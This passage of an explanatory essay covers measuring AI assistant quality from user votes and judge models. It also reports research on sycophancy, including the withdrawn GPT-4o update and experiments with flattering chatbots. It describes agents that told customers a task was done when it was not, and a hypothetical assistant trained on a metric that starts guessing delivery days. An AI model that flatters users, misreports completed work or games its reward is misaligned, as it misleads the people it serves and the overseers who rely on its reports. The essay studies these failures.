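However, the index's weights come from the same volunteers' votes. The index can correct for score differences between rated and unrated answers, but not for differences between voters and non-voters whose answers score the same. Suppose two customers get replies with identical scores, and only the dissatisfied one votes. A model fitted to that vote will predict that both are dissatisfied.

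Another possible explanation is that the six metrics miss much of what users value. If satisfaction really fell by 0.362 and the metrics captured only 8% of that, the index would fall by 0.029, as it did, even without self-selection. A small estimate therefore isn't evidence that the index has removed a bias. If the update made answers less complete but much clearer, satisfaction could rise while the index fell.

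The direct estimate for all themes is doubtful as well. The share of ratings that were positive fell from 17% in February to 15% in March, a difference that chance could easily explain. An increase of 0.164 appears only after sampling and adjustment, so the two methods may disagree partly because that estimate is fragile.

Amazon then used the index to evaluate another update before any user had seen it. The researchers generated new answers to old questions, scored them and predicted a small improvement of 0.029. This is the most attractive use of a fitted metric, but also the one where mistakes are hardest to catch, because it produces no user ratings to check the prediction against.

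### An experiment to decide between the explanations

Amazon could randomly assign users to the old or new version, ask a random sample of each group how satisfied they were, and follow up until nearly everyone sampled had answered. If ratings were scored as 0 or 1, 500 answers per group would give the difference in satisfaction a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish a 16-point increase from a 6-point fall.

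If the survey agreed with the index but the volunteered ratings didn't, self-selection would be the better explanation. If the survey and the volunteered ratings both showed an improvement that the index missed, the metrics would be at fault. The researchers could also check this directly by adding the version to the regression:

surveyed satisfaction = constant + weighted sum of the six scores + *δ* × new version

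If *δ* is clearly different from zero, the update changed satisfaction in some way that the scores don't capture.

One such experiment would answer the question for one update. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a paper from Spotify, shows that a score can predict individual users' reactions well even when *changes* in the score don't predict whether a product change will help. A company that wants to skip A/B tests needs evidence from many earlier changes of the same kind. Schultzberg looked for such evidence in 183 headline tests from the news site Upworthy. A judge's clarity scores were precise, but changes in them explained only about 2% of the variation in the effects on clicks. Clarity may have been a poor measure to choose for Upworthy, which is known for teasing headlines.

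The judge can also be slightly worse at recognising good answers from the new version. In Schultzberg's example, it passes 90% of the old version's good answers but 87% of the new version's, and a real improvement of 2 points appears as a fall of 0.25 points. Grading more answers makes the result more precise but does not correct this error.

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result at Nubank, a digital bank. Judge scores from before release correlated strongly with A/B test results, which included customers' own ratings. Nubank had tuned its judges to match human graders, not customers, so fitting to user feedback isn't always necessary. But versions reached customers only if the judges scored them at least as high as the current one, so the tests provide little evidence about lower-scoring versions.

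### Overfitting

A formula overfits when it fits chance patterns in the sample instead of lasting preferences. Suppose a company tests 30 metrics that are unrelated to satisfaction and to one another. With 80 votes, the strongest correlation with satisfaction will still typically be about 0.26, positive or negative. AutoMetrics chooses from about 30 candidates. With GPT-4o-mini as judge and only 37 travel plans for training, it scored −0.03 on new plans, while a plain judge scored 0.20.

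A fitted formula, like a revised judge prompt, therefore needs testing on fresh data. With few votes, the company can use cross-validation, as *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) does when predicting satisfaction with a coding assistant. This splits the data into five parts, fits the formula on four, tests it on the fifth and repeats until each part has been the test set. Some models in that study also use regularisation, a penalty on large weights that makes the formula less sensitive to a few unusual votes.

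Fitting more weights requires more data. Cao and colleagues fitted 87 weights, typically with over 2,000 labelled comparisons per dataset. A shop with 80 votes would do better to choose three or four criteria in advance. It should also keep the most recent month's votes for testing, because a random split can't show whether weights fitted to earlier votes still work.

### Drift and refitting

Fitted weights are specific to one judge. If a new judge graded helpfulness half a point lower, the shop's formula would predict an 8-point fall in satisfaction with no change in the replies. Subtracting a constant may not fix this. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes a proposal-selection system in which Mistral Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1. The new judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the top-30% selection changed. Reweighting cannot recover differences that no longer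 appear in the judge's scores. Sunkavalli tested five version changes, and all of them shifted how severely judges graded essays, some toward harsher grading and others toward more lenient. Ryan and colleagues found that metrics built with one model worked less well with another, and they recommend rerunning the whole procedure when a better model arrives.

The weights can also go out of date even if the judge stays the same. *PromptOps* (2026) notes that a fixed judge may agree less with people when users ask different questions or the company changes its policies. Before Christmas, for example, the shop's customers might care more about delivery dates than in June. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses a fixed set of old answers and human grades to distinguish changes in the judge from other changes. If the judge's scores on those answers change, the judge has changed. If they stay the same while scores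 on new answers fall, something else caused the drop.

To find out whether the formula still predicts satisfaction, the shop needs new feedback. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, recommend a simple test for each new version of an assistant or period of time:

average error = average of (actual satisfaction − predicted satisfaction)

Suppose the formula predicts 71% satisfaction after an update, but only 60% of 150 new votes are positive. The error is −11 points with a margin of about 8, so the shop should refit the formula. In Landesberg and Narayan's test, a formula fitted to one assistant worked for three others but was wrong by 0.31 for one they had deliberately made unhelpful. GPT-5 supplied the "true" scores, so the experiment tests the statistical method but not whether the metrics track user satisfaction.

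If it has enough votes, the shop should also check the main groups of replies, such as long and short ones, separately, because errors can cancel out in an average. The new feedback has to come through the same channel as the old.

No fixed schedule suits every company. A company should refit the weights immediately when it changes the judge. If it changes the assistant, or customers' questions change noticeably, it should run the error test first. The number of votes limits how often testing or refitting is worthwhile. The test has a margin of about 10 points with 100 votes and 5 points with 400. A shop with 28 votes a month would need more than a year to collect 400, so it would do better to run an occasional survey. Refitting every month on so few votes would mostly make the weights jump around. Whenever the weights change, the shop should recalculate earlier months with the new ones,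 or its chart will mix changes in satisfaction with changes in the formula.

A company that releases updates based only on the fitted score will stop collecting the evidence that could prove the score wrong. Schultzberg recommends still A/B testing a random share of those updates.

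## Satisfied users with failed tasks or flattering answers

Fitting a metric to customers' votes makes sense only if the company's goal is to improve their satisfaction. A customer can be satisfied with an answer because she doesn't yet know it is wrong, or because it flatters her.

Suppose the customer asks the shop's assistant to move her delivery to Thursday. The assistant replies that it has, and she presses thumbs-up, but the change never reached the courier. Her vote is no evidence that the assistant completed the task correctly (task success).

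### Satisfaction and task success

Three Amazon researchers compared the two in *GAUGE*, using AI agents that could look up and change customers' records. Language models played the customers. Their requests came from τ²-bench, a collection of retail and airline tasks with known correct outcomes, so the researchers could check whether, for example, the agent had changed the right order. They tested 25 agent configurations, built on models from six providers, in about 3,700 conversations.

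Three people also rated 150 conversations from 1 to 7 without knowing whether the agent had succeeded. These conversations appear to come from a separate set of 720, all run with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in twelve configurations. The researchers had deliberately impaired four of the configurations, for example by ending every conversation after six steps.

The judge models matched the raters' satisfaction scores about as closely as the raters matched one another, which is a very good result by the usual standard of validation. But the raters' satisfaction was unrelated to whether the agent succeeded at the task. The agent failed in 23 of the 40 conversations they scored 5 or higher (57.5%), nearly the same as its failure rate across the whole sample (57.3%).

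In one retail conversation, a customer wanted the T-shirts in all his pending orders changed to the same purple one. The agent said it had finished, and the customer ended the chat. The raters gave the conversation 5.5 on average. Twelve of the agent's 13 actions were correct, but it left one order unchanged, which a real customer would have discovered when the wrong shirt arrived.

One of the crippled agents, which stopped after six steps, failed every task, yet its average rating of 4.64 was the second highest of the twelve configurations. Its conversations ended before anything had visibly gone wrong.

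The researchers also wrote a rubric that had the judge model act as an operations supervisor. The judge received the agent's actions as well as its words, and prioritized whether the agent had followed company policy and resolved the task.

| Conversations | Rated by | Rated on | Failures among those rated 5 or more | Failures overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Three people | Satisfaction | 57.5% | 57.3% |
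| 150 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Satisfaction | 59.5% | 57.3% |
| 150 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Policy and task | 47.6% | 57.3% |
| About 3,700 | Judge model | Satisfaction | 32.7% | 40.2% |
| About 3,700 | Judge model | Policy and task | 20.0% | 40.2% |

In the larger set, 20.0% of the conversations that passed the supervisor rubric had failed, half the average rate. That figure is not comparable with the raters' 57.5%, because the two come from different conversations. On the raters' sample, the supervisor rubric lowered the failure rate by only about 10 points. With this rubric, the judge also gave full marks to the T-shirt conversation, so access to the agent's actions did not guarantee that it would detect a missing one.

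The researchers conclude that satisfaction carries essentially no information about task success, which is too strong to apply to real customers. The raters were readers with no parcel at stake, and their instructions deliberately separated satisfaction from whether the agent had solved the problem, asking them to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics". Their scores for perceived helpfulness were also unrelated to success, but the raters could see only what the agent had told the customer, and many of the failures were not yet apparent.

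The finding is therefore mainly about satisfaction at the end of a chat. If the shop surveyed customers the day after the parcel was due, they would know much more about whether the assistant had helped them, and their answers would probably match task success more closely.

People can also miss a visible mistake. The researchers looked at satisfaction ratings for conversations with AI mathematics tutors. Twelve of the 31 conversations rated at least 8 out of 10 had reached a wrong answer. In one, the problem had each of 11 players pass a ball to every other player three times. The tutor correctly worked out that each player makes 30 passes, but then confirmed a total of 165 instead of 330. The conversation got 10 out of 10. To show that satisfaction was uninformative here, we would also need the failure rate among the lower-rated conversations.

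### Choosing between agents

The supervisor rubric was much better at ranking agents than at judging single conversations. Its average scores for the 25 configurations had a rank correlation of 0.94 with their success rates. When two agents' success rates were at least 10 points apart, it scored the worse one higher less than 1% of the time.

Among 87 pairs that were closer than that, the judge preferred the worse agent 31% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 95% confidence interval runs from 11.6% to 50.0%, so the judge may have done far better than guessing or no better. Some of the agents counted as worse may also not have been, since most of the measured success rates had a standard error of 3 or 4 points.

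Averaging the scores of four judges left the error rate unchanged at 31%, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Declining to choose when the scores were very close reduced the error rate to 14.8%, but left more than half of the close pairs undecided. A company choosing between two similar versions of its assistant would then need to check task success directly or run an experiment with users.

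Averaging also made the satisfaction rubric more useful. Its average score was higher for the better agent in about 90% of pairs at least 10 points apart, and it did as well as the supervisor rubric on closer pairs. Agents that leave people more satisfied tend to succeed more often, even though one customer's satisfaction is poor evidence that their task succeeded.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

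In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, days after releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model before users see it, had generally looked good, but none of the evaluations in its release process measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy was not an explicit part of their testing, and several were more worried about its tone and style. Despite the testers' impressions, OpenAI released the update because of the positive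 signals from users, and later described this as the wrong call.

The release reached all users on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from usage data and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. User feedback had supported the mistaken release, but it also helped OpenAI recognize the mistake. The A/B test had counted votes and preferences, and those totals didn't distinguish a more helpful model from a more flattering one.

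User feedback had also helped to train the update. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score a model's responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including some to the model's memory, had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

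An example with invented numbers shows how a small change in weights could do this. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can answer with honest criticism or with praise.

| | Main signal | User approval | Total at 80% main, 20% approval | Total at 60% main, 40% approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Praise | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

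Training makes honest criticism more likely with the first set of weights and praise more likely with the second, although neither signal's score for either answer has changed.

OpenAI gives no figures for how much each change contributed, so it is reasonable to treat the votes as one probable cause. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to offer some users an early version. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, adds that OpenAI would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This would still rely on users' opinions, but users would form them after they had seen how the advice worked out.

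### Experiments with flattering answers

Controlled experiments can show whether flattery itself raises ratings. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known ones, three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being someone an online community had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported or criticised that person. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

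Participants rated the quality of the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher. In the live chats, the difference was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. People who had talked to the supportive chatbot were also 1.03 points more convinced that they had been right and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. Even so, they said they were more likely to use it again.

These experiments had no neutral chatbot, so the difference in ratings combines the appeal of support with the unpleasantness of blame. According to the 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the critical chatbot in the live chats was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. Some participants were presumably in the right and had good reason to give it a low rating.

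In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic chatbot or a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. The sycophantic chatbot got higher ratings for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and for making people feel valued (by 0.73). For practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero.

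In another study, 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. In a three-week trial, people assigned to the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those assigned to the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). Ratings collected after each chat would not have shown this, because the people using the sycophantic chatbot consistently found their conversations more helpful.

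More flattery doesn't always bring higher ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with four sets of instructions. One put accuracy before agreement, two asked for mild or strong sycophancy, and the baseline didn't specify a manner. After a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to accept a wrong answer, 81.9% of the accuracy-first version's final answers were correct, compared with 59.6% for the baseline and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic version.

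Two hundred people then discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. The accurate version received the lowest satisfaction ratings, but the baseline scored about as high as the two sycophantic versions. The experiment didn't separate agreement from warmth, so the accurate version may have scored lower because it sounded colder. The experiment also didn't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the policy questions had no correct answers and the test of accuracy was separate.

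In a second experiment, 198 people each wrote two emails and revised them after feedback from one of the versions. A judge model rated the final emails about equally good whichever version people had used. The tasks were easy, though, and flattery might do more harm to someone who needs criticism to find a serious mistake.

The clearest contrary result comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), in which users rated a more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. The 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, and for most of the decisions they then talked to one of the two chatbots. Of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic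 one.

The table lists the change in ratings when the more agreeable version replaced the less agreeable one.

| Study | Less agreeable version | More agreeable version | Change in users' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Critical | Supportive | Quality +0.46 on a 7-point scale |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral | Sycophantic | Emotional support +0.54 standard deviations; information and advice about the same |
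| Naveed and Fain | Accuracy first | Baseline | Satisfaction +0.64 on a 5-point scale |
| Naveed and Fain | Baseline | Mildly or strongly sycophantic | No significant difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary | More sycophantic | Usefulness −0.07 points; enjoyment −0.03 |

One explanation that fits all five rows is that people dislike blame and cold neutrality, but ordinary assistants are already agreeable enough that more flattery adds little. The subject may also matter, because people describing a quarrel probably want comfort more than people choosing an investment do. If this explanation is right, a company that measures only satisfaction has little reason to make its assistant more flattering, but has a reason not to make it less flattering.

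The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment also helped people, despite favouring the side they were already on. It improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on decisions with a correct answer. It also brought the choices of people with opposite leanings about 0.22 standard deviations closer together, although 82.3% of the 249 researchers surveyed had predicted it would push them apart. The more sycophantic chatbot brought them almost no closer. Users slightly preferred the ordinary chatbot, which also had the better effect on their decisions.

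A survey that asks only whether customers were satisfied is unlikely to reveal flattery, but also asking whether the assistant agreed with them too easily might help. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people who rated chatbots on sycophancy gave the highly sycophantic ones far higher scores, by 2.32 standard deviations. However, Cheng's participants often described a chatbot that merely echoed their views as "objective" or "fair".

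### Training on a metric

A metric can predict satisfaction well until a company trains its assistant to score highly on it. Suppose the shop's assistant names a delivery day in half of its replies, always after finding the order, and 90% of those customers are satisfied. In the other half, it can't find the order and tells the customer so, and 50% of them are satisfied. Overall satisfaction is 70%. A metric that gives 1 point for naming a day and 0 otherwise has a correlation of 0.44 with satisfaction.

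The shop then trains the assistant to raise this score, and the assistant starts naming a day in every reply, guessing when it can't find the order. The average score rises from 0.5 to 1. If only 30% of the customers who received a guess are still satisfied when the day comes, overall satisfaction falls to 60%, 10 points lower than before the training. It would have been 90% if the old pattern had held.

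| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that name a day | 50% | 100% |
| Satisfaction predicted from the score | 70% | 90% |
| Actual satisfaction | 70% | 60% |

All the replies now get 1, so the score also no longer distinguishes between them. Naming a day had predicted satisfaction because it was a sign that the assistant had found the order, which was what customers valued. Once training rewarded naming a day, it stopped being a sign of that. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to become less informative once people use it as a target.

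A real rubric has more criteria, but a model produces many responses during training, and training reinforces any feature that raises the score, even if it doesn't help the customer. The same thing happens more slowly when staff rewrite the assistant's instructions until its score improves, or release whichever version scores highest. A metric that worked well for monitoring can therefore fail as a target, even if it closely matched users' judgments in the past.

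Training directly on customers' votes would remove the judge model's errors but not the underlying problem. If customers vote at the end of the chat, a confidently guessed delivery day may please them as much as a real one, and the votes will then rise along with the score. The shop needs at least one measure that it doesn't use to train the model or choose between versions. It could compare the promised days with the courier's records, or survey a random sample of customers after delivery.

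### When to overrule the user

This doesn't make a judge model's opinion better than the customer's, because the judge still has to guess what she needed and whether she could follow the answer. She can tell that an answer was confusing without checking a database. Even after withdrawing its update, OpenAI said that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Users also seem more discerning than the experiments on flattery might suggest. Ibrahim's participants credited the sycophantic chatbot with emotional support but not with better advice. Someone who wants comfort after a bad day isn't making a mistake by rating a comforting answer highly, and it would be odd for a company to mark that answer down for containing little new information.

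Measures of task success can also be wrong or incomplete. In *GAUGE*, an agent that changed every order but one scored zero, the same as an agent that did nothing, although customers would reasonably prefer the first. A measure may also reflect the company's interests rather than the customer's. If a shop refuses returns after 14 days, an assistant that refuses one on day 15 has completed its task, but the customer may still have good reason to be dissatisfied. Recording her complaint as an error would hide that customers dislike the policy.

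A company that overrules a customer's rating should therefore be able to name what she didn't know or what her rating left out. The courier's records might show that her delivery date never changed, or she might have given a different rating a week later. The answer may also have affected somebody else, as when a chatbot persuades a user that he owes his friend no apology. A low score from a judge model is not enough, because the judge may have missed what made the answer useful.

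The shop should keep the original vote even if it has a good reason to change it. If it recorded the customer as dissatisfied because the delivery change failed, it would no longer have a record that she left the chat believing her parcel would come on Thursday. If it measures satisfaction and task success separately, it can find satisfied customers whose tasks failed and contact them before their parcels are late.
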